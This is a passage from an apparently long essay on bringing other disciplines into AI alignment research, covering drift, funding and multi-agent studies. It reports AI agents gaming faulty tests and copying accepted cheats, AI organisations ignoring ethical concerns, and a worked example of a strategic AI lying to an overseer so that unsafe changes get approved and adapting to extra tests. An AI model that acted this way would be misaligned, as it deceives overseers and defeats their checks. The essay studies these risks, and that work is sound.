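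Efforts to prevent drift may make this outcome more common. The safest way for fellows to show that their work is relevant is to study a current language model with a method that AI researchers already accept. If mentors reward that every year, the programme will gradually become another machine-learning fellowship, with participants who have unusual degrees. Aron Vallinder's project in the same cohort, on cultural evolution among language models, shows that a fellow can work on AI without giving up their expertise. PIBBSS described the project as in line with the research he was already doing, and a conference on multi-agent systems accepted it as an extended abstract. Only a few projects in any cohort seem to manage this.

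### How nanotechnology lost its original question

Nanotechnology shows what can happen to a whole field when people widen its definition and money follows. Eric Drexler popularised the term in the 1980s for a specific idea, which was that engineers would build intelligent machines out of individual molecules, and that these machines would copy themselves. He and his associates at the Foresight Institute expected enormous benefits and tremendous dangers. (The same institute later helped fund the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship.)

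*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) reconstructs the next two decades from interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings and press coverage. Most scientists who had heard of Drexler's idea dismissed it as science fiction, but some liked the word "nanotechnology" and used it for any research at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, including a great deal of existing physics and chemistry. The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, said that Drexler had inspired him to enter the field. He borrowed some of the futurists' excitement when he spoke in public, but rejected their self-replicating machines.

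The wider definition also suited people in Washington. Funding for biomedical research was growing quickly while funding for physics and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was a way to get elected officials excited about the physical sciences. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and public funding for nanotechnology research then grew tenfold by 2005 in both the United States and the European Union. American universities had about a dozen nanotechnology centres in 2000, and within a few years nearly every major university with natural sciences had a centre or programme.

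The vocabulary changed just as quickly. *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology* (Arora, Youtie and colleagues, 2013) covers 21 years of papers in the field. The share using a term beginning with "nano" rose from less than 10 percent in the early 1990s to nearly 80 percent by 2010. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) reports that publishers had launched 18 nano-journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010.

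These numbers do not measure how much of the work was new. Arora and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the influence of policy from real scientific development, and think both played a part. In Slate's *Why I'm Suffering From Nanotechnology Fatigue* (2016), a scientist who had studied nanoparticles since 1989 wrote that a colleague called the word "nanotechnology" "a 14-letter fast-track to funding". Others admitted privately that it was a convenient label for what they had done for years. Granqvist and Laurila note that in the early 2000s most scientists who worked at the nanoscale still described themselves as members of their old disciplines.

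Most scientists' work had therefore hardly changed, but the field's goal had. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned that nanotechnology and other technologies could wipe out humanity. Scientists who had benefited from the futurists' visions now found them embarrassing, and one biophysicist said that researchers should divorce themselves from the "lunatic fringe". The futurists, who had started the discussion and worried most about the dangers, lost their influence over the subject.

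Studies of nanotechnology suggest that the number of people joining the field and the money available both contributed to its drift. *Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) describes how the futurists and government officials at the centre of the field first widened its boundaries to gain resources. Those resources attracted scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, who claimed to belong and widened the field further. The original groups then tried to narrow it again. Grodal and O'Mahony (2017), in *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, observe more generally that diverse communities often unite around an ambitious goal and then fall short of it.

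The funding also seems to have changed the research itself, not only its labels, though not in the way the futurists had wanted. *The impacts of science and technology policy interventions on university research* (Jung and Lee, 2014) compared patents from 1996 to 2007 and found that American universities drew more on knowledge from industry after the initiative began. Relative to other institutions, they also explored fewer novel technologies and became less likely to produce breakthroughs.

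The parallel with AI safety has limits. If Smalley was right that Drexler's machines were impossible, the scientists who abandoned them lost very little. The general alignment framing also has no multibillion-dollar programme behind it, so researchers have much less financial reason to adopt the word "alignment". Recruits to AI safety also depend on mentors and funders who care about AI risk, whereas Drexler never controlled the grants. That could change if governments or large foundations began to fund "alignment" in the broad sense.

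A broad label can also bring pressure to show practical relevance. Rip and Voß describe how politicians in the late 2000s began to ask what they were getting for their money. In the Netherlands, nanotechnology researchers who had been free to list possible applications of basic work had to frame much of the next programme around energy, water, health and food. There was also political pressure to spend 15 percent of the budget on research related to the technology's possible risks. A funder with clear goals can therefore regain some of the control it loses by using a vague label, but in this case that took most of a decade.

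Relabelling has also been a problem within AI safety itself. In 2024, "Safetywashing", by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and found that on many of the benchmarks the two rose together. A developer could therefore report an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues wanted safety researchers to concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

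The models in that study are now out of date, but the comparison is still a sensible check on a recruit's work. A neuroscientist whose method raises a safety score may only have helped to build a more capable model. A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can measure something important, but a higher score on it gives little reason to think that an extra safety researcher made the difference.

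### What happens when a grant ends

Evidence from other sciences suggests that many researchers who change direction for a funder later change back. Madsen and Nielsen, in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, matched 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with grants on themes the funder chose changed their research interests slightly more than those who proposed their own topics. After the grants ended, both groups tended to return towards their original interests. This agrees fairly well with what Myers found for targeted NIH grants.

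The money may not even cause the initial change. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* examines a Swedish foundation's calls for specific types of research. Applicants' topics moved closer to the calls than those of similar scientists who did not apply, but winning and losing applicants did not differ significantly. Perhaps people apply when they are already moving in that direction, or perhaps writing the application moves them. In either case, comparing PIBBSS fellows with scientists who never applied would make the fellowship look more effective than it is.

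Proposals can also mislead funders about what researchers go on to do. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 26,510 European and American projects and the resulting papers. The European Union wanted research closer to patients and health systems, and the descriptions of its collaborative projects shifted strongly in that direction. The publications shifted less, and basic biomedical research remained central. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as laboratory results being easier to publish, but a funder who read only the descriptions would have been too optimistic.

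Researchers can change their wording much faster than their research. According to the BMJ Group, a comparison of the same 1,967 American medical grants in 2024 and 2025 found that words associated with diversity disappeared from the abstracts at ten times the rate of other words. These researchers were removing words that had become a political liability, while a scientist who relabels old work as alignment would be adding words. Either change takes little effort and doesn't require a different experiment.

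Researchers could use the same methods to study people who join AI safety, comparing what they publish before, during and several years after a fellowship. Text analysis would detect that a political scientist had gone back to studying parliaments, but it would probably miss a contract theorist whose models no longer allowed for catastrophic actions. Someone who understands the field would therefore have to read at least a sample of the papers.

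### Why recruits drift

Recruits who keep a university post need to publish papers that their home discipline will value. In its account of the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS said that such incentives can affect which topics fellows choose and how they define their projects. This could lead to drift. For example, a referee for a political science journal wants to know what a manuscript adds to political science, so the author expands that part and cuts the discussion of AI to a closing paragraph. The author's next project then builds on the published paper.

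Research can drift away from advanced AI when recruits are allowed to keep publishing where people already know them, because their home discipline still decides what work is rewarded. PIBBSS also noted that aiming for papers delays criticism from others in the field. Alignment researchers may not see a mistaken assumption about AI until the author has spent two years working from it.

Easier problems also tempt researchers away from advanced AI. Economists can often make an alignment problem solvable by assuming that the agent can't do severe harm or doesn't understand the situation better than the principal. They can defend each simplification, but after several, the model describes an ordinary employee rather than an advanced AI. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about people who turn to work that looks less unsolvable. Machine-learning researchers surely do this too, but researchers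 from other fields can fall back on their own discipline's established methods and on colleagues who will appreciate the simplified result.

Researchers cannot yet test methods for controlling AI on systems much more capable than people, so they depend on one another's judgement about whether their work is relevant. PIBBSS has tried to supply some of this judgement through exercises close to the test for drift. In each of three reports over three months, its 2023 fellows had to give a theory of change, which explains how the project would lead to the intended benefit. They also wrote a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that the project had failed and explained why.

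But most drift probably happens later. Feedback PIBBSS collected on the 2024 fellowship showed that, among other things, structured support after the programme needed improvement. Better support would cost money, but asking former fellows the same questions once a year would cost almost nothing, and might at least make them notice that their answers had changed. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* similarly advises that funders who want to alter the direction of research will probably have to change some of the other things that influence researchers, as well as targeting their money.

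A very wide definition of alignment makes this harder to correct. If the United Nations counts as an alignment system, as it does for Konya and colleagues, nobody has an obvious reason to object when a recruit goes back to studying votes in the General Assembly, and the recruit may sincerely believe that nothing has changed. A physicist whom Granqvist and Laurila interviewed similarly said of nanotechnology that it was nice to have something so broad that "failure is not an option".

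Recruiters could try to use the wide definition for invitations and a narrow one for judging the work. PIBBSS already does this to some extent when it asks fellows for a theory of change. It can insist on the narrow definition as long as most of the people who choose projects and hand out money came to the field because of the risk from advanced AI. If people who came for the parallels with other fields ever outnumber them, the newcomers will have a say in the definition too.

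## Whether groups of AI agents make institutional and biological research more relevant

If advanced AI works in large groups, a recruit who goes back to studying norms, firms or ant colonies may still be doing work relevant to AI safety. Developers now run hundreds of AI agents on a single job, with managers, reviewers and shared files. People who compared AI with institutions in 2022 were drawing an analogy, but some AI systems have since become organisations in a fairly literal sense, so a sociologist can directly study how rules break down inside one.

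Group behavior matters for safety because developers mostly test one model at a time. Agents have coordinated harmfully in real incidents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a group often lacks safety properties that its members have.

### How one cheat spreads

The best evidence that knowledge of human groups applies to AI comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About 80 percent of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. Vaid forbade the agents from writing code to fit the test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete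 the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

When Vaid's agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where each could open a record of what its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automated check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

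A third of the team agents cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Vaid took the main hypothesis from social psychology. People tend to do what they see others do, and they follow a rule less when they see someone break it with approval. To test whether approval has the same effect on AI agents, Vaid showed them the same cheat and changed only its label. The agents copied it far more often when the record marked it as accepted. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the system had accepted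 it.

Social psychology does not explain everything here. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. That disapproval should have deterred the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, but 59 of them still cheated. Vaid's other explanation is that the record also shows agents a working method, which they could not easily find by writing honest code.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, the share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, but only to 12 percent when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem,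 so the amount of cheating depends heavily on the task. Vaid also compared networks in which an agent's neighbours were linked to one another with networks in which they seldom were. This comparison would interest sociologists, but the experiment was too small to show whether the difference mattered.

This work easily passes the test for drift. Vaid recommends that developers label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and let honest agents warn the team before then. Vaid works at Harvard Business School's Artificial Intelligence Institute and borrows a theory of norms to study AI agents, which is close to what supporters of the general alignment framing hope for. However, there is no sign that the framing, or any programme based on it, brought Vaid to the subject.

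### A consultancy staffed by AI

Dividing up work can also lead a group to behave badly, even if nobody sets out to cheat. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents that used the same model. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, the client wanted higher profits for a regional bank, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects. In one, the agents had to decide which hospital patients to treat for possible sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

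With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on Anthropic's published standards of behaviour. Single agents refused more of the consulting jobs, but this explained only about 22 percent of the ethical gap. An AI model had graded the proposals, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of them without knowing whether an organisation or a single agent had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ethics rating was 0.38 for the organisations and 0.72 for the single agents.

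The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers split each job into parts, and an agent whose only task was to search the web or project revenue did not consider whether the whole plan was acceptable. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers did not help much. In one run of a project to recommend news articles, an agent who had written a fairly balanced algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

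Anyone who studies organisations would recognise this pattern, and Shen and colleagues point out that psychologists call part of it diffusion of responsibility. But Shen's team works at Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and found the pattern by reading transcripts, without needing an organisational sociologist.

They also sampled 90 organisations that differed in hierarchy, size, roles and lines of communication, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on any of these. This result is awkward for such a sociologist, because scholars of organisations have spent decades studying how structure affects behaviour. Either AI organisations differ from human ones in this respect, or the experiment was too simple to show the effect. A specialist might be well placed to find out which.

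### Army ants and inherited strategies

PIBBSS fellows began studying groups of agents earlier than most. Matthew Lutz, the 2023 fellow who had studied army ants, wanted to know what a collective of language models could do that a single, more powerful model could not. According to Carruthers (2024), in *Ant Inspiration in AI Safety*, Lutz had worked in architecture before his doctorate on the ants at Princeton. Army ants join their bodies into bridges and scaffolds without a leader.

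Lutz argues that because worker ants do not reproduce, natural selection acts on the colony, and the workers cooperate for its good. The colony is therefore an extremely effective predator made of simple parts. If developers keep whichever group of AI agents performs best as a whole, they too are selecting at the group level, and the group could become destructive without any agent aiming for that.

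Biologists have an exact way to describe this, the Price equation, which Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies to firms that employ both people and AI agents. The equation splits the change in a trait into selection between groups and selection within them:

average number of copies × change in the trait's average = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

Each covariance measures how far having the trait goes together with leaving more copies. As a hypothetical example, take two teams of four agents. The first has three honest agents and one cheat, and the second has one honest agent and three cheats. For the next project, the developer makes copies of each agent as follows:

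| | Copies of each honest agent | Copies of each cheat | Total copies | Honest share before | Honest share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 4 | 5 | 17 | 75% | 71% |
| Second team | 1 | 2 | 7 | 25% | 14% |
| Both teams | | | 24 | 50% | 54% |

Within each team, cheaters leave more copies than honest agents, but the overall share of honest agents still rises because the more honest team leaves many more copies. In the equation, selection between the teams contributes 0.3125 and selection within them contributes −0.1875. Dividing the sum, 0.125, by the average of three copies per agent gives a rise of about 4 percentage points.

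A developer could use this to decide whether to reward agents or teams. But the answer depends on why the first team did well. If the developer judged teams with something like Vaid's faulty test, the team with more cheats would score higher, and selection between teams would favour cheating too. The biology is correct in both cases, but safety depends on whether the developer measures the right thing. Harré, who works in a school of computer science, also draws on Ostrom's rules for shared resources as a way to change which behaviour is rewarded.

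Lutz does not seem to have published results from his fellowship project. By June 2024 he held a joint post at Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, and the University of York. One early experiment there resembled the game of telephone. One of 8 to 16 agents knew the truth, the others started with guesses, and they talked in changing pairs. Several false versions soon spread. The finding is useful to anyone who deploys such agents, but the experiment's design draws little on ant research. Carruthers says the ants prompted Lutz's interest in AI safety and does not mention PIBBSS, so it is hard to say how much the fellowship contributed.

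AI researchers can also use research on ants without recruiting the people who did it. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025), a test of how well language models coordinate, cites Lutz's papers on ant bridges and scaffolds. This may not make AI safer. *LLM Collectives Self-Organize to Solve Problems Following Hallmarks of Biological Collective Intelligence*, for example, draws on groups of cells and organisms to design more capable AI systems.

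*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reported clearer results. In the experiment, 12 agents played a game in which one agent could give money to another, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, but donors could see how generous the recipient had recently been, so an agent could gain from giving only through its reputation. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

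Only groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew more cooperative over the generations, and only in three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of at least half of what they had, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation grows only if the first generation is generous enough, though five runs are too few to establish that.

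They also let agents spend resources to punish one another, because a well-known finding from experiments with people is that punishment can support cooperation. This finding held for the Claude groups, which became somewhat richer with punishment, but reversed for groups of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which became much poorer because they punished too often.

The models are now long out of date, and the behaviour of 12 agents may reveal little about that of thousands. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, has since reported on populations of agents that settle on one of two words. Larger populations were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became effectively certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A population could settle on the word that its members individually favoured less.

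Vallinder and Hughes noted that cooperation is not always desirable, since agents could cooperate to fix prices. For AI risk, the worse case is agents that cooperate to evade human control. PIBBSS helped fund the study, and Hughes works at Google DeepMind. The project continued Vallinder's earlier research, so it is weak evidence about recruitment.

### What developers can do that managers cannot

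Developers can copy, retrain and inspect AI agents, so findings about groups of people or animals may not hold for them, or not for long. The experiments provide much of the evidence for this.

When Vaid gave Claude Opus 5.5 the record with an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It would be surprising if a human group resisted its peers so consistently. When Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, the ethical disadvantage of using an organisation rather than a single agent fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consulting jobs and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. This gap was mostly absent in OpenAI's models, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a group. Better training of individual models may therefore help more than a better theory of organisations.

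But better training has not worked everywhere. On the news task, single agents and organisations both improved with Opus 4.5, but the gap between them stayed the same. Vaid also cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so developers cannot assume their models will resist bad examples in every setting.

Another difference is that a developer can replace an agent with an equally skilled one that remembers nothing, whereas a firm cannot do this with its whole staff between projects. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Seventy percent of them cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 percent cheated, so starting a new agent can remove much of a bad habit. A developer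 could also delete rejected cheats from the shared record, though Vaid has not yet tested whether that stops them from spreading.

Inspecting models' internal activity has helped less so far. Vaid trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to recognise when the model had been told that it could cheat. The scale was set so that an agent working alone scored 0 and an agent with explicit permission to cheat scored 1. Agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. This fits the idea that acceptance works as permission, but the margins of error overlap.

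All this makes research on human groups less reliable for predicting how AI will behave. It is still a good source of experiments, because a psychologist who knows the research on norms already knows of factors worth varying, such as approval, warnings and the number of bad examples. A recruit would have to accept that some findings will no longer hold when the next model comes out, which is unusual for people who hope to discover lasting facts about groups.

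### Losing influence without a rebellion

Being able to retrain agents helps less when the group also includes people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that even a well-aligned group of AI systems can have bad effects once it interacts with human institutions and changing incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of how this could end in catastrophe.

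They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people's work and thought to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income pays for labour. Firms provide what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work.

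Suppose AI systems come to do most of that work better and more cheaply. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Less money goes to workers, so they have less influence over what gets produced. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies enriched by AI use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse. Humans might remain comfortable for a long time while losing the power to decide anything important, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy.

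This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think aligning individual systems is not enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome. AI is easy to copy, which helps developers control a group of agents but worsens this problem by letting firms replace workers faster than people can learn new skills.

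The step from lost wages to lost political power is the least certain. People could keep their votes and own shares in AI companies. Political scientists have studied a rough parallel in states that rely on oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens, and they still disagree about how much this weakens democracy.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about conflict. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces the danger but none that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. Their expectations can also matter as much as the facts, as when customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it will fail. Jedlička expects that the approach of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before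 the technology does.

This criticism is fair in that the scenario says little about resistance, but Kulveit and colleagues did consider it. They ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and answer that economic pressure would also weaken the political and cultural means of stopping it. The disagreement is about whether resistance would succeed, which probably depends most on timing. A strike works while employers still need the strikers, so people who organise early have a much better chance than those who wait until AI can replace them. Jedlička does not claim that resistance would make the outcome safe, since a major conflict over AI could itself do great harm.

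Here, at least, a political scientist or sociologist could contribute something that developers cannot get by retraining a model. Yet the people who wrote the scenario were not recruited from those fields. Its six authors include Kulveit and Ammann of the Prague group, along with machine-learning researchers, and none listed an economics or sociology department. Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, joined the discussion as a critic.

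The scenario is also so broad that a recruit's research could lose focus. The recruit could avoid this by trying to refute a single step in the argument, for instance by finding out whether citizens kept their influence in states that stopped needing their taxes and, if so, what protected it.

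## The alternative of writing specific problems for each discipline

A recruit who wants to refute one step of a long argument first has to work out which step matters. AISI, the UK institute behind the Alignment Project, tries to work this out in advance. Its alignment team breaks proposals for safe AI into smaller problems, states them in the language of particular disciplines, and pays specialists to solve them. An economist can work on one of these problems without believing that markets and AI systems are fundamentally similar.

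Writing specific problems for each discipline probably does more than the general alignment framing to keep recruits working on problems that matter for advanced AI. It is less clear whether this approach reaches people who would otherwise have stayed away, and the projects AISI has funded are too recent to judge by their results.

### From a safety argument to a list of problems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. Nobody can yet write a complete one for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and UK AISI says that no known technical safeguard is reliable beyond that level. The alignment team instead writes sketches, in which it sets out the claims a developer would have to defend and then looks for missing arguments or evidence.

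Its first sketch is about debate, the training method for which Irving and Askell wanted help from social scientists in 2019. AI systems argue over a question, and the designers try to set the rules so that honest, accurate answers win. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
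3. The systems will behave in much the same way once people start using them.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

The second claim has a gap suited to complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires. A dishonest debater can quickly build an argument with a hidden flaw that an honest opponent might need an impossibly long time to find. Complexity theorists can look for debate rules that remove this advantage, and they do not need to know how developers train language models to do so.

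The first claim raises a problem for learning theorists. A system might avoid trying certain behaviour during training so that training never reinforces it, and the proofs about debate would then describe a game the system never learned to play. Cognitive scientists also have a problem to work on, because the people who judge debates may be consistently wrong about some topics.

The fourth claim may be the hardest to defend, though it looks harmless. A system proven to answer 9,999 of every 10,000 questions correctly would still make 100 errors in a million answers. Most of those errors would do little damage if they fell at random, but a system that could choose where to make them might put all 100 where they would do the most harm.

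According to AISI, most of these problems do not depend on progress on the others, and a specialist can understand one without knowing the full argument about debate. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* advises readers to go straight to their own discipline. AISI thinks that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only the existing problems. But it admits that many of its listed open problems are not yet concrete enough to work on.

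AISI also draws up such a map because researchers who cannot see how the parts of the field depend on one another tend to pick problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter more. Economists drift in a similar way. A list cannot stop an economist from assuming that the agent is harmless, but it can explicitly identify that assumption as the one to remove, as AISI did with Carroll's theorem.

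### What would a strategic AI reveal?

The first problem on the institute's economics list is to work out what information models would reveal if they were more strategic, and whether people can design rules that make them reveal more. AISI points out that current models already flatter and deceive people, which is arguably a sign of strategic behaviour.

A hypothetical example shows why this is a real problem for an economist. An AI system proposes changes to a company's software and reports whether each change is safe. Sixty of every 100 are safe. The system can identify which ones, but the human overseer cannot, and approves a change only when at least 90 percent sure that it is safe. The system's objective is to get as many approvals as possible.

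An honest system would get 60 approvals. Suppose instead that the system is strategic, and that the overseer knows how often it lies, perhaps from studying thousands of its earlier reports. The system can do better than 60:

1. It calls all 60 safe changes safe.
2. It also calls *x* of the 40 unsafe changes safe.
3. An overseer who reads "safe" can then be 60/(60 + *x*) sure. This is at least 90 percent as long as *x* is no more than about 6.7.
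4. The system therefore lies about 6.7 unsafe changes in every 100, and the overseer approves about 66.7 in total.

The overseer gains nothing from the reports, even though only a tenth of the approved changes are unsafe, compared with 40 percent of all changes. An overseer who insists on being 90 percent sure that a change is safe is treating one unsafe approval as nine times as bad as a safe approval is good. The harm from the 6.7 unsafe changes therefore cancels out the benefit of the 60 safe ones, and the overseer would have done equally well by refusing every change.

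Suppose we add an independent test that catches half of all unsafe changes, and the system knows this. The system can lie about twice as many changes, lose half of them to the test, and still get 6.7 past the overseer. The test helps only if it catches more than five-sixths of unsafe changes, because by then the system is already lying about all 40 and cannot compensate by lying about more. An engineer who tried the test on a system that did not adapt would conclude that it had halved the danger.

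The example uses a model of persuasion that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. AISI lists three other branches of the same literature, and each gives a different answer:

- In models of cheap talk, the overseer cannot rely on any reporting rule, and lying costs nothing. The system would call everything safe, so the overseer would ignore it and approve nothing.
- In models of verifiable disclosure, the system can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. An overseer can treat missing evidence as a bad sign, so the system does best to supply evidence for every safe change. The overseer then approves the 60 safe changes and no others.
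- In models of delegation, the overseer stops asking for reports and lets the system choose freely from a limited set of options.

An economist could therefore help a developer decide what form an AI system's reports should take. AISI suggests this when it asks whether limiting the form of a message would make a deceptive system reveal more. In the example, the overseer might accept only test records that the system cannot alter.

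Some of AISI's questions go beyond the standard models. For example, an AI system that knows it is in training may debate differently to avoid being changed, and AISI points to work that represents partial awareness of training as imperfect memory. A forecast can also change what it predicts, as when drivers avoid a road because they heard it would be jammed, so it is unclear what kind of forecast developers should reward. These questions easily pass the test for drift, since people who oversee AI systems have to decide which reports to trust.

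### Who won the first grants

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. AISI wrote in the grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, that progress would need people from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before".

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, then shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

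UK AISI treated relevance as a serious requirement. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks completing the proposal with a research sponsor, and AISI says they used this time partly to clarify how the project would help. AISI pays winners monthly in arrears, provided they report on agreed milestones. PIBBSS also asked its fellows how their work would help, but it could not withhold two years of funding from someone with a poor answer, a power AISI has only until a grant ends.

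The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead the project closest to the problem above. They and their colleagues study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. They also study what they call memory design. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, whereas an employer cannot make an employee forget last year's negotiation. A system that could not recall which of its earlier reports people had checked might find it harder to learn when it can lie without being caught.

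Bergemann and Morris are a good match for a problem list. AISI's economics page cites their work twice, once on information design and once on rules that work even when the designer knows little about the participants. They could see that their expertise was relevant without anyone comparing AI systems to firms or organisms. Neither they nor AISI seem to have said whether the page led them to apply.

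AISI and several winners' institutions have described 11 of the 60 projects in some detail. The descriptions come from AISI's announcement, TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), Brooks's *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (2026), Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and the ELLIS Institute (2026).

| Lead researchers | Field | Subject |
|---|---|---|
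| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Economics | Incentives, information and memory |
| Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | Economics | Misalignment and trust between people and AI |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Physics | A training method with more predictable results |
| Yonatan Kahn | Physics | Simulated physics data for testing theories of learning |
| Linglong Kong | Statistics | Whether corrective training is a reliable safeguard |
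| Bei Jiang | Statistics | Estimating the risk of very rare failures |
| John Duchi, with Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Statistics and engineering | Data that reflect people's honest preferences |
| Ben Van Roy | Engineering | A mathematical model of how training produces misalignment |
| Zhijing Jin | Computer science | Guarantees for groups of AI agents |
| LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio | Computer science | An AI system designed to have few goals of its own |
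| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | Computer science | Models that notice when people are testing them |

Social or natural scientists lead four of the 11 projects, two in economics and two in physics. No biologist, political scientist, sociologist or lawyer leads any. The sample is small and not random, since AISI chose three of the projects to show the range of its grants and the institutions publicised their own staff. Even so, as in the PIBBSS record, fields that already use a lot of mathematics seem to do well. Since that pattern appears under both approaches, the absence of institutional scholars may have little to do with how anyone describes alignment.

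At least two of the 11 teams are not newcomers to AI safety. LawZero exists to build safer AI, and Andriushchenko had already set up a research group on AI safety and alignment. The economists and physicists are the most likely newcomers, because they are known for work on other subjects. Counting the newcomers among all 60 would require checking each team's earlier publications. This would be worth the effort, because a fund that mostly pays existing AI safety researchers is not recruiting, even if the work it funds may be excellent.

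In a year or two, we may be able to estimate the Alignment Project's effect better by looking at what the shortlisted teams it didn't fund went on to do. Irving (2025) wrote in November that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that AISI needed another £13–17 million to fund them. The partners then added £12 million, but 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals still received nothing. Those 41 teams were presumably not much worse than the winners. If most of them work on alignment anyway, the grants changed fewer careers than the number of projects suggests.

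There are no results from a second round. In February 2026 the government said one would open that summer. By August, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

### Why Irving wants new disciplines

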